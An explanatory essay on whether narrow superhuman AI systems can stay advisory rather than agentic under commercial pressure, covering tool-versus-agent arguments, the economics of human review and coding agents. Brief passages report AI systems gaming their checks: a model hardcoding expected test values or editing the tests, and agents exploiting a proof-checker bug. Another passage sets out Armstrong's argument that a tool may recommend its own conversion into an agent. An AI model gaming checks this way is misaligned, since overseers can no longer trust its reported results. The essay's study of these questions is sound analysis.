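# Can narrow superhuman AI systems stay non-agentic under commercial and competitive pressure?

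## What makes a system narrow, superhuman or agentic

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that has learned to do one kind of task, such as playing chess, reading medical scans or predicting the shape of a protein, and can do little else. Some narrow systems now beat every human expert at their task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind. A biologist enters the sequence of amino acids that makes up a protein, and AlphaFold returns a predicted three-dimensional structure, then stops. The biologist decides whether to use the prediction in an experiment or a drug programme.

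People who worry about advanced AI have long found this arrangement attractive because the system only returns information on request, and people choose and carry out any action that follows. They call such a system tool AI, or non-agentic. An agent pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions itself. Much of the industry's effort now goes into general assistants, which run on a general-purpose model and handle requests in many domains. These assistants have been turning into agents, and companies have begun to connect narrow systems to them. Whether something like AlphaFold can stay narrow and non-agentic under that pressure is an open question in AI safety, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts as the system.

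### Breadth, competence and autonomy

Breadth, skill and independence are easy to confuse because humans have all three. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates them in a diagram of three overlapping circles: intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and autonomy (independence of action). Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to keep AI out of the region where all three overlap, reads the letters AGI (usually "artificial general intelligence") as autonomy, generality and intelligence together. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives an example for each circle alone. An auction-bidding bot acts without supervision but has little skill and no range. A small language model responds on almost any subject, though not very well, and takes no action. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is extremely good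 at that one game.

Narrowness is best judged by a system's inputs and outputs, not by how many things its developer trained it to do. Aguirre points out that language models are general because predicting text well takes so many different abilities, although some people call them narrow since they learn largely from that one task. In return for its limits, a narrow model has a predictable scope. No person can foresee a top chess program's moves, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but the program will only play chess.

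"Superhuman" describes performance on a particular task. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI systems by performance and generality (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reserves the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans. It places AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish in that grade, and AlphaGo one grade lower, among systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Aguirre, however, counts Go among the games at which AI already beats everyone. This small disagreement is a reason to ask which task and measure someone means by "superhuman". The label also doesn't carry over to related tasks. For example, AlphaFold's accuracy in predicting protein structures is no evidence of skill at choosing which protein a new drug should target.

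Autonomy is harder to define. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviewed 21 scholarly works and compiled from them a list of attributes of agentic AI, including complex goals, coordination with other agents and memory of past interactions. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that designers and users make. They argue that greater capability makes it possible to give a system more autonomy but does not determine how much people give it, and that less autonomy may still be better for a given task.

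There is also a difference between acting without supervision and acting on anything that matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, handle this by adding a separate scale for efficacy, a system's power to change its surroundings. It runs from systems that can only observe to systems with near-total control of a physical environment. They score four systems from 0 to 5 on each of their scales:

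| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are two researchers' judgements, not measurements. AlphaGo gets a higher autonomy score than ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot that could only converse, because it works out and plays a strategy without human oversight. It gets a lower efficacy score because a move in Go changes nothing outside the game.

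### Where four systems fall

AlphaFold is narrow, superhuman and takes no actions, but its predictions still influence what people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy, although it could not do anything online, because its responses influence what people think and decide. The same reasoning applies to a predicted protein structure that leads a laboratory to pursue a particular drug. Morris and colleagues list protein folding as an example of their second-highest level of autonomy, at which the AI drives the work and the human gives guidance. That is an odd description of a model that does nothing until somebody supplies a sequence, and it makes more sense for a research project organised around the model's predictions.

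A Waymo robotaxi shows that a narrow system can be highly autonomous. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* puts self-driving software in the same class as chess programs because neither can do much beyond its intended application. People control the conditions in which a Waymo car is meant to work, which regulators call its operational design domain, but nobody approves its lane changes. For California, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog, within a mapped area. It rules out driverless operation where snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The company can tighten these limits at any time. If a car meets conditions outside them, its software must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, without a driver's help.

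People have moved that boundary more than once. According to Waymo, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a change to the company's service area in November 2025 and left the other conditions the same. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips while it updated its software, but its cars kept driving themselves on surface streets, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

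Waymo (2026) estimates that its vehicles prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million autonomous miles. That is a strong record, but it does not meet the strict definition of superhuman because the comparison is with ordinary drivers on similar roads, not the best ones.

A general assistant with tools has the breadth that the other systems lack. The one in the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could operate a web browser and send instructions to other software. Its scores date from April 2025. Assistants in late 2026 often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those scores for autonomy and goal complexity are probably too low for them. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only humans combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Assistants have since moved a good way towards the middle of the diagram, though unevenly, and they are superhuman at only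 some tasks.

The fourth case, a chess engine, has no fixed place on the autonomy scale. Stockfish's developers describe it as a program that analyses positions and computes the best moves. It doesn't include a graphical board, so users have to install a separate program to see one. Somebody going over a lost game uses the engine as an adviser. But Lichess, a free chess website, also lets software hold accounts and play. According to its instructions for developers, any engine that uses UCI, the standard protocol for chess engines, will work immediately when they plug it into a small program called lichess-bot. The engine's moves then become moves in a real game. The September 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19 offered users stronger play and more accurate analysis from the same download.

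### Displaying an action and executing it

Holden Karnofsky had described this interchangeability years earlier. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a charity devoted to the risks of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

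In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. The tool then shows its user that action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is his main example of a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could act as an agent by speaking its answer on television, or as a tool by listing its top candidate answers with a score for each.

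If the steps are separable, a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the instruction to execute with an instruction to display. Karnofsky meant this as reassurance, but the reverse change is just as possible, and Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep pushing people to make it. A little work can greatly change what the system does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser program that recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. Both programs could use the same forecasting.

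Karnofsky thought the steps were separable in practically all software of the time. They clearly are in a chess engine, which finishes its calculation before anything moves. An assistant that repairs a computer program is a harder case. It runs the code, reads the error message and picks its next step from what it finds, so a person can't review a complete plan before it starts acting. Karnofsky anticipated some of this. A tool would take the data set D as fixed, and if more data would help, it could recommend collecting them or use a small set of safe actions that people had approved in advance. People might later drop some of their checks on data collection, once the steps were clearly working as intended. This concession is sensible, but it also describes how a tool could gradually become an agent as people remove checks one at a time, each for a good reason.

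### Model, scaffold, product and organisation

The same engine can advise or play, so "non-agentic" means little unless we say what it applies to. The model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it call other programs, receive the results and continue. A tool call is a request from the model to another program. The product is what a company ships, including the models, scaffold, interface and permissions. The organisation that uses the product, such as a laboratory or hospital, has its own rules about who signs off on what.

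Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and scaffold. Aguirre makes a related point about composite systems, in which a central model works with several narrower ones and ordinary software. The whole system can be general and highly capable even though no single component comes close to being both. Aguirre presents this as a hopeful design, provided that people can monitor and control how the parts work together. Without that oversight, developers could use the same design to build an agent from parts that each sound harmless when described separately.

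In its simplest arrangement, protein structure prediction is non-agentic at every level. A biochemist pastes an amino acid sequence into a web page, a structure model returns a set of coordinates with confidence scores, and the biochemist decides whether to make the protein.

Suppose instead that the biochemist asks a general assistant for a version of an enzyme that survives higher temperatures. The assistant sends a sequence to the structure model, uses the prediction to change a few amino acids, and sends the new sequence, repeating this several hundred times. Then it orders DNA for the best candidate from a supplier. The structure model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same as before, and every call runs the same calculation that the biochemist used to run from the web page. The model is still narrow and non-agentic, but it is now part of an agent.

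Human review, a step at which a person must examine and approve an output before it takes effect, would change this only partly. If the DNA order waits for the biochemist's approval, the product still conducts the search alone but can no longer buy anything alone. It is then agentic in searching and advisory in buying, so a company could truthfully describe it either way. A laboratory can also undo the review by having staff approve every order unread, which leaves the decision to the product. A laboratory that uses only the web page does the same if it has a standing rule to synthesise every protein above a certain confidence score, even though the product there is purely advisory.

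A model on its own is almost always non-agentic, so calling it non-agentic is a weak assurance. Even a language model only produces text, and it needs a scaffold to turn that text into an action such as a purchase. But developers retrain general models to use tools and scaffolds better, and a model with that training is ready to run an agent in a way that AlphaFold is not. A model's breadth is therefore more informative than whether it is agentic on its own.

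Whether narrow superhuman systems can stay non-agentic depends on three questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether the model stays narrow, which its training data and the inputs and outputs it handles will settle. The second is whether the product stays advisory, which depends on which programs it can call and what it can do before a person steps in. The third is whether people still decide, which the product's design alone cannot settle. Keep the Future Human sets the standard that people be centrally involved and not delegate the key decisions to the AI. Whether a laboratory meets that standard depends on how often its reviewers change or reject an output and whether they have the time and knowledge to do so. In the enzyme search with an approval step, the structure model stays narrow, the product is advisory only about the purchase, and whether people still decide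 depends on whether the biochemist reads the order.

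## Why systems that act tend to displace systems that advise

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes a well-known argument against relying on tool AI. He expects customers, companies and armies to prefer systems that act, for two reasons. First, agents work faster and more cheaply because nobody has to wait for a person. For example, a biochemist who reads every DNA order before it goes out will get through fewer rounds of design than a rival whose AI assistant places the orders itself. Second, Gwern thinks agents will give better answers, because a system that chooses what to examine and try can learn more than one that takes its data as given. Either claim could be true without the other, and the case for the speed claim is much stronger.

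### The reviewer as the slow step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much anyone can gain by speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a job takes *a* minutes of machine analysis and *r* minutes of human review, and a better model makes the analysis *k* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

(*a* + *r*) ÷ (*a*/*k* + *r*).

If a task takes *a* minutes of analysis and *r* minutes of review, speeding up only the analysis can't make the whole task more than (*a* + *r*) ÷ *r* times as fast. For example, if a report needs 50 minutes of analysis and 10 minutes of review, a model that cuts the analysis to 1 minute reduces the total from 60 minutes to 11, making the process about 5.5 times as fast. Even an instantaneous model would make it only 6 times as fast. If the firm uses the 1-minute model and also drops the review, the report takes 1 minute, 60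 times as fast as it was originally.

Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to do an analysis and a human takes 10 minutes to review it. Removing the review makes the job 1.2 times as fast. If a better model does the analysis in 1 minute, removing the review makes the job 11 times as fast. Gwern concludes that the gain from replacing the human grows as the AI improves, and may eventually justify using an AI that is worse in many other respects. High-frequency trading is the extreme case. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions.

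As computing gets cheaper, human review takes up a larger share of the budget. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. Suppose an analysis costs $20 to run and $20 to review. At a fourfold fall each year, it would cost $1.25 to run after two years. If the review still cost $20, its share of the total would have risen from half to 94%.

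The sixtyfold figure assumes that somebody is waiting for each report. A firm with thousands of unrelated reports can hire more reviewers and keep them all busy, so review becomes an ordinary labour cost and no longer limits output. It can also review only a sample. If staff check one report in ten, the average time per report falls to 2 minutes, still 30 times as fast as the original process. Neither remedy helps much in trading, where a late decision is worthless, or in the enzyme search, where each new sequence depends on the result of the last.

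People can also become the less reliable part of the process. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players compete with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the engines did most of the playing, and people who weren't grandmasters won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. The example shows how a reviewer can start to make results worse as the engine improves, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before, though chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well because every game ends in a clear result.

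### Whether acting improves the answers

Gwern argues that systems can act at every level of machine learning. Within one calculation, a model can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to work on a hard case. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to learn from next. In the outside world, a system can run an experiment and learn from the result.

Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic. Locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 tests at random doses, but only 10 if each test uses the midpoint of the remaining range, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. If ε is the error allowed, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε with random doses and to log(1/ε) with chosen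 ones. This is a toy problem, and Gwern cites more modest gains, of 50% or more, for some realistic experimental designs.

Sometimes a fixed data set contains nothing useful to learn. A collection of random robot-arm movements, for example, would probably include no successful grips for a model to learn from, whereas a robot that tries, fails and adjusts can learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

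These examples are convincing, but most of them concern agency inside the model or during its training. A chess engine repeatedly decides which lines to search more deeply, but its user still receives a list of moves. AlphaGo needed millions of practice games, but the finished network only turns a position into a recommended move and an estimate of who is winning. Gwern has shown that agent-like processes will often produce the best tools, but not that those tools must act on the world. Only experiments require outside access, and a person can run the ones the model recommends. Relying on a person brings back the delay, so for experiments the argument about better answers is largely the argument about speed.

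The separation between advising and acting weakens when a developer trains a system on how people respond to its advice. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then adopted REINFORCE, a learning method that also accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. Viewers still saw a list of suggestions, but the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern makes a similar argument about Google Maps, which Karnofsky used as a model of a tool. Google presumably tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase usage, and drivers who follow the directions alter the traffic that later directions depend on. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". Genewein and colleagues warn that even a question-answering system trained only to predict accurately could gain from steering its users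 towards more predictable questions. AlphaFold has no such incentive, because it was trained on a fixed set of known structures and its score doesn't depend on what biologists do with its predictions.

Gwern also offers a general proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can do, since it can choose to take no action except communicating, so it will do at least as well as the tool and will do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and that it looks far enough ahead for its exploration to pay off. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the two kinds of system will be equally intelligent.

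The logic is sound, because the best option in a larger set is never worse than the best option in a smaller one. But the proof covers only the best possible performance of each kind of system, and a buyer cares what each is worth after costs. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. They also make more expensive mistakes. An agent that orders the wrong DNA wastes money and weeks of work, whereas a model that guesses wrongly about an old data set wastes a little electricity. And the option of doing nothing is valuable only if the agent uses it at the right times, so somebody has to test and monitor whether it does. A structure predictor that can't place orders needs no such supervision. After these costs, an agent is worth more than a tool for some tasks and less for others, and the proof doesn't show which tasks those are.

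Errors are a bigger problem in longer tasks. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data officer, told Axios for *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* that an agent's overall solution is accurate only if every step is. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 50 steps succeeds about 61% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A programming agent does better because it can run tests and repair its mistakes, but many office tasks have no equivalent of a test suite.

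### When the best plan is to become an agent

In the arguments so far, people turn tools into agents because it suits them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own answers could also push people to do this. Suppose a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the available resources. These include money, energy, influence and the AI itself, which may be more useful than all the rest. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

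The plan need not be explicit about turning the AI into an agent. One of its many steps might be to copy the AI's software into an agent, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considers an indirect way of making it an agent.

Several readers objected in the comments on the post. One said that a tool given a limited instruction, such as to make a million paperclips and stop, would disobey it by creating an agent that never stops. Someone replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest becoming an agent. Another objection was that people have plenty of experience with tools that stay tools, from hammers to compilers, and that Google Maps doesn't respond to a request for directions to one town with directions to another. One participant admitted that the argument works in a toy example and said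 the real question is how far it generalises.

Armstrong's argument hardly generalises to narrow systems. It needs a system that can propose almost any course of action and has enough information about itself to include itself in its proposals. AlphaFold returns atomic coordinates and cannot express a plan. A general assistant meets both conditions. If asked how to speed up an enzyme project, it may well recommend connecting a structure predictor to an automatic search, which would be sensible advice and would not require a hidden motive. Product managers already have the same idea without an assistant's help. One reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agentic when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", which seems the more pressing worry.

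### Where acting adds little

Some questions leave an agent with nothing to do beyond answering them. If someone asks for the prime factors of a large number, one reply settles the matter. A computer can check that reply instantly by multiplication, so removing the check would save almost no time.

Mathematical proof is increasingly a field in which AI systems can be useful without acting on the outside world. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The systems that find such proofs may run for a long time and divide the work among many agents, but they deliver a text, so mathematicians lose little by denying them access to anything except the page and the checker. But the checker has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a group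 of agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others adopted the trick.

Human review is also easier to keep when the physical work is slow. If a laboratory needs six weeks to make and test a protein, a 10-minute review lengthens the process by about one part in 6,000. Genewein and colleagues point out that in biology generally, an AI may produce hypotheses at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions and living organisms involved. By Amdahl's law, removing the review would therefore barely speed up the process. Waiting for a reviewer can still cause delay, since an order that arrives on Friday evening may not be read until Monday.

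The advantage of a system that acts therefore depends heavily on how broadly the task is defined. Predicting the structure of one protein takes a single query, and an agent could add nothing to it. But laboratories usually want the structure as a step toward an enzyme that works or a molecule that binds. That longer task takes many predictions in sequence, and there a system that can act has the advantage again.

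### When a firm keeps the reviewer

A firm's choice about review comes down to four quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain a serious error, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss to the firm from each error that gets through, and *R* the cost of one review. Without review, the firm expects to lose *eL* on each output. With review, it loses *e*(1 − *c*)*L* through the errors that the reviewer misses, and it also pays *R*. Review is the cheaper policy when

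*e* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

Suppose a model makes a serious error in 2% of its reports, reviewers catch 60% of these errors, each uncaught error costs the firm $5,000, and a review costs $20. Review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 per report, which is more than its $20 cost, so the firm keeps reviewing.

If a better model makes errors in only 0.5% of reports, the same review prevents an average loss of $15 but still costs $20, so the firm drops it. The break-even error rate is about 0.67%. If the better model has eliminated the obvious errors, reviewers may also catch a smaller share of those that remain, which would raise the break-even rate.

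Lower liability can also lead a firm to drop the review, even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose the error rate stays at 2%, but customers bear most of the damage and the firm pays only $1,500 of each $5,000 loss. The review now saves the firm $18 and costs $20, so the firm drops it and passes most of the cost of the extra errors to other people, even though the review prevents $60 of harm for every $20 spent. To an outsider, this looks the same as a firm dropping the review because a better model has made it wasteful.

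Rare disasters can justify the review. If one report in every 100,000 contains an error that costs $10 million, preventing 60% of such errors is worth $60 per report, which is more than enough to cover the review. But a company with only $2 million to lose would go bankrupt before paying the rest, so the same protection is worth only $12 per report to its owners. Gwern lists the fear of very bad outcomes among the things that may slow the adoption of agents, along with regulation and failures that affect many systems at once. That fear restrains a company only to the extent that the company would pay for the outcome.

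Human review also causes delay, which counts against it. In high-frequency trading, the profit lost by waiting is far larger than the reviewer's wages, so reviewing individual trades would not be worthwhile at any realistic error rate. A hospital or laboratory usually loses much less from a delay and much more from an error.

### Two firms and a liability charge

Competition can push firms to drop reviews they would all rather keep. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists race dynamics and coordination failures among the factors that make every other AI risk worse.

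Two firms sell the same AI service, and each must decide whether to keep human review. If both keep it, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm becomes faster and cheaper and earns $14 million, while the other loses customers and earns $4 million. If both drop it, each earns $6 million, because neither has an advantage, price cuts pass the savings on to customers, and well-publicised mistakes put some buyers off the service altogether. The last column shows profits after a law makes any firm without review pay an average of $5 million a year for the harm it causes.

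| Firm A | Firm B | Profits of A and B without the charge ($m) | Profits of A and B with the charge ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps review | Keeps review | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Drops review | Keeps review | 14 and 4 | 9 and 4 |
| Keeps review | Drops review | 4 and 14 | 4 and 9 |
| Drops review | Drops review | 6 and 6 | 1 and 1 |

Without the charge, each firm earns more by dropping review, whatever its competitor does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the competitor keeps review, and 6 instead of 4 if the competitor drops it. Both firms therefore drop review and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the charge, each firm earns more by keeping review. It earns 10 instead of 9 if the competitor also keeps it, and 4 instead of 1 if the competitor drops it.

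The charge has to exceed $4 million, the most that a firm can gain by dropping review while its competitor keeps it. With a charge of $3 million, a firm still earns more by dropping review if its competitor is careful ($11 million rather than $10 million), but less if its competitor is careless ($3 million rather than $4 million). The market therefore settles with one careless firm earning $11 million and one careful firm earning $4 million. A charge that applies to only one of the two, perhaps because the other operates abroad, would simply punish the firm within reach of the law.

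Real firms compete year after year and can respond to each other's conduct, which makes cooperation easier than in this example. Customers may also be able to tell a careful firm from a careless one. If they will pay more for the reviewed service, that premium has an effect similar to the charge.

### Whether markets reward control

Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure against human oversight to last. They accept that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent, and they mention proposals such as Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting on it. But human feedback is slow and expensive during and after training, and any tasks that still need people become bottlenecks that firms will want to automate. They predict that the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents. They base this forecast on incentives, with the same reasoning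 as Gwern's economic argument, and don't try to measure how strong the pressure is.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations in control. But they agree with Gwern about requiring a human to approve every action. In most settings, they write, this sacrifices so much of the benefit of automation that either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

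They draw a different conclusion. Approving each action is only one form of oversight, and in their view an extreme one. A company can also audit a system before and during its use, monitor it and step in when something looks wrong, limit its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They expect businesses to pay for such controls because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They think the risks of handing over whole tasks will naturally limit the practice, though it will remain tempting.

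They don't assume that markets will manage this alone. Races to the bottom on safety have been common, and their examples include garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each case companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and the race stopped once regulation made the companies bear it themselves. The liability charge in the example above works the same way. Inspections and safety labels can also help.

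Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo moved cautiously, had the best safety record and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also discuss Tesla, believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes. Four companies are too few to establish that, but losing a licence to operate is certainly a commercial penalty.

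With robotaxis, the market rewarded a well-controlled agent, since a product that only advised drivers would not have been a robotaxi. The normal-technology view therefore gives a reason to expect safe agents, but a much weaker reason to expect that narrow systems will stay advisory.

Social media is their counterexample. TikTok's success pushed competitors to make their own feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the manufacturer within days, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect users. A market can punish careless automation only when someone can see the damage and identify who caused it, and a flawed legal document or a badly chosen drug target may go unnoticed for years. The essay also leaves out military AI, where Gwern thinks the pressure towards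 autonomy is especially strong.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay optimistically predicted that there would be few cognitive tasks in which AI could far outperform people, as it has in chess. That prediction has dated, since mathematics now looks like a large exception. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The case for regulation and liability doesn't depend on that prediction, though. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene however capable the models become.

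Genewein and colleagues are less confident that governments will use those chances. They expect economic and military rivalry to work against any country that slows down alone, and they consider binding international rules hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic. They also think a large, visible accident could change public opinion and liability law enough to stop some developments. The two accounts differ most over whether regulation can reach all the important competitors, and whether it can do so before a product spreads.

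### What buyers have done so far

Agents have already become a large business. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies share 70% of the corporate market for AI coding tools. The venture capital firm Northzone estimates that AI applications bring in $150 billion to $200 billion a year, of which coding accounts for 20–30%, according to a Fortune commentary by one of its partners, *AI productivity tools are overhyped and overfunded. Investors should look elsewhere* (Malhi, 2026). That implies $30 billion to $60 billion for coding, which is consistent with Rojas's figure of $34 billion. Both coding totals include tools that only suggest code.

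Anthropic, whose products include the coding agent Claude Code, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while its losses grew (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). By the end of October, its annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). These figures cover the whole company, including customers who only ask questions, so they show the scale of demand for AI but not how much of it is for agents.

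Investors want advisory products to disappear faster. Malhi writes that a tool needing human supervision "simply cannot compete" with a product that does months of work in a weekend. Northzone has invested in companies that sell such products, so this claim is good evidence of what the firm wants to fund but weak evidence of what customers will buy. Sellers' predictions have the same limitation. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told Axios at the start of 2026 that within a year answering questions would be the least useful thing AI could do.

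Surveys of buyers give very different figures depending on what counts as an agent:

- Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 500 business leaders in 2026. It found that 88% of their organisations were using or testing agents, up from 72% a year earlier, and that use in live operations had risen from 40% to 71%.
- Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, another vendor's survey, covered 740 executives at large companies. About half (51%) reported agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed anything that met Sinequa's definition of a true agent.
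- Digital Applied (2026) collected lower figures from two research and consulting firms. Gartner found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and McKinsey found that no more than 10% were scaling them up in any one business function.

Most of these organisations still keep people involved. Among the companies in Zapier's survey that use agents, only 30% of leaders said the agents handled most of their tasks without human intervention. The consultancy Deloitte found that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while 21% had a mature system for governing them. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* identifies risk management as the real constraint on agents, and 49% of the security decision-makers in its survey named agents as a concern. This caution supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that errors slow adoption, although it may also reflect how new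 the products are. If the caution comes mainly from high error rates, the review threshold implies that it will fade as models improve.

Agents have gone furthest in coding. In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations said they used agents to write code for live products, though only 42% trusted them to lead development work under human oversight. Anthropic sells these agents, so its figures may overstate their use, but the threshold would predict this pattern. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, told Axios that coding has an ideal workflow for AI and that other office work is ten times messier. Programmers can test code automatically before it reaches a customer, and they can usually reverse a bad change. That keeps the error rate and the loss per error low, so a human check on each step is worth less in coding than in most other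 work.

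## How chatbots and coding assistants went from suggesting to acting

The technical step from suggesting to acting can be small, as coding tools show. A language model only produces text, and a developer turns it into an agent by adding a loop that passes some of that text to other programs as instructions.

### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop's software has a function that takes a percentage discount off a basket. A test checks that items costing $20 and $30 come to $45 with 10% off, but the function returns $40. A programmer asks a coding agent to make the test pass.

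1. The scaffold sends the model this goal and a list of tools: reading a file, changing a file and running the tests.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format, to run the tests.
3. The scaffold recognises the format and runs them.
4. It adds the result ("expected 45, got 40") to the record of the task and sends the whole record back to the model.
5. The model's next call reads the file, which shows that the function subtracts $10 instead of 10%. Another call corrects the line, and a fourth runs the tests again. They pass.
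6. The model outputs an ordinary message saying that the bug is fixed. The message contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

Leaving out the tools themselves, the loop fits in a few lines:

```
record = goal + list_of_tools
repeat up to 50 times:
    output = model(record)
    record = record + output
    if output has no tool call: stop
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    record = record + result
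```

The line that runs the tool call makes this an agent. If the developer adds a line before it that waits for the user to click "approve", the user decides on every action. Deleting the approval line lets the software make those decisions, much like the change from displaying an action to executing it that Karnofsky described. A commercial product needs far more code than this, for example to keep a faulty command from damaging the user's computer, but a developer can write all of it without changing the model.

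An agent's stopping rule needs as much care as its permissions. "Stop when the tests pass" works only if passing means the code is right. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, sometimes passed tests by writing code that just returned the expected values, or by changing the tests. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites this as evidence that training for effectiveness makes AI systems behave less like tools. This behavior is at least evidence that an agent can satisfy a stopping rule without doing the job.

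### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It ran on OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on public code, and displayed a suggested line or function ahead of the cursor. The programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or kept typing. GitHub said this would spare people from tediously searching the internet for answers. Copilot couldn't run anything, so programmers kept full authority over their work while typing less.

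In April 2024 GitHub previewed Copilot Workspace, which could take a bug report, draft a plan and propose changes to several files. GitHub said it built the tool because programmers often get stuck at the start of a task. The software now made the first choice of what to change and where, though the programmer could edit the plan before it wrote any code.

In February 2025, GitHub previewed agent mode, which let Copilot edit files, read the resulting errors and try again without a new request. Copilot still asked before running commands on the programmer's computer. Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, compared it to an airline's first officer, who can fly the plane alone. Two rival code editors, Cursor and Windsurf, had introduced similar agents about three months earlier. GitHub didn't cite competition as a reason, but the timing suggests it was one.

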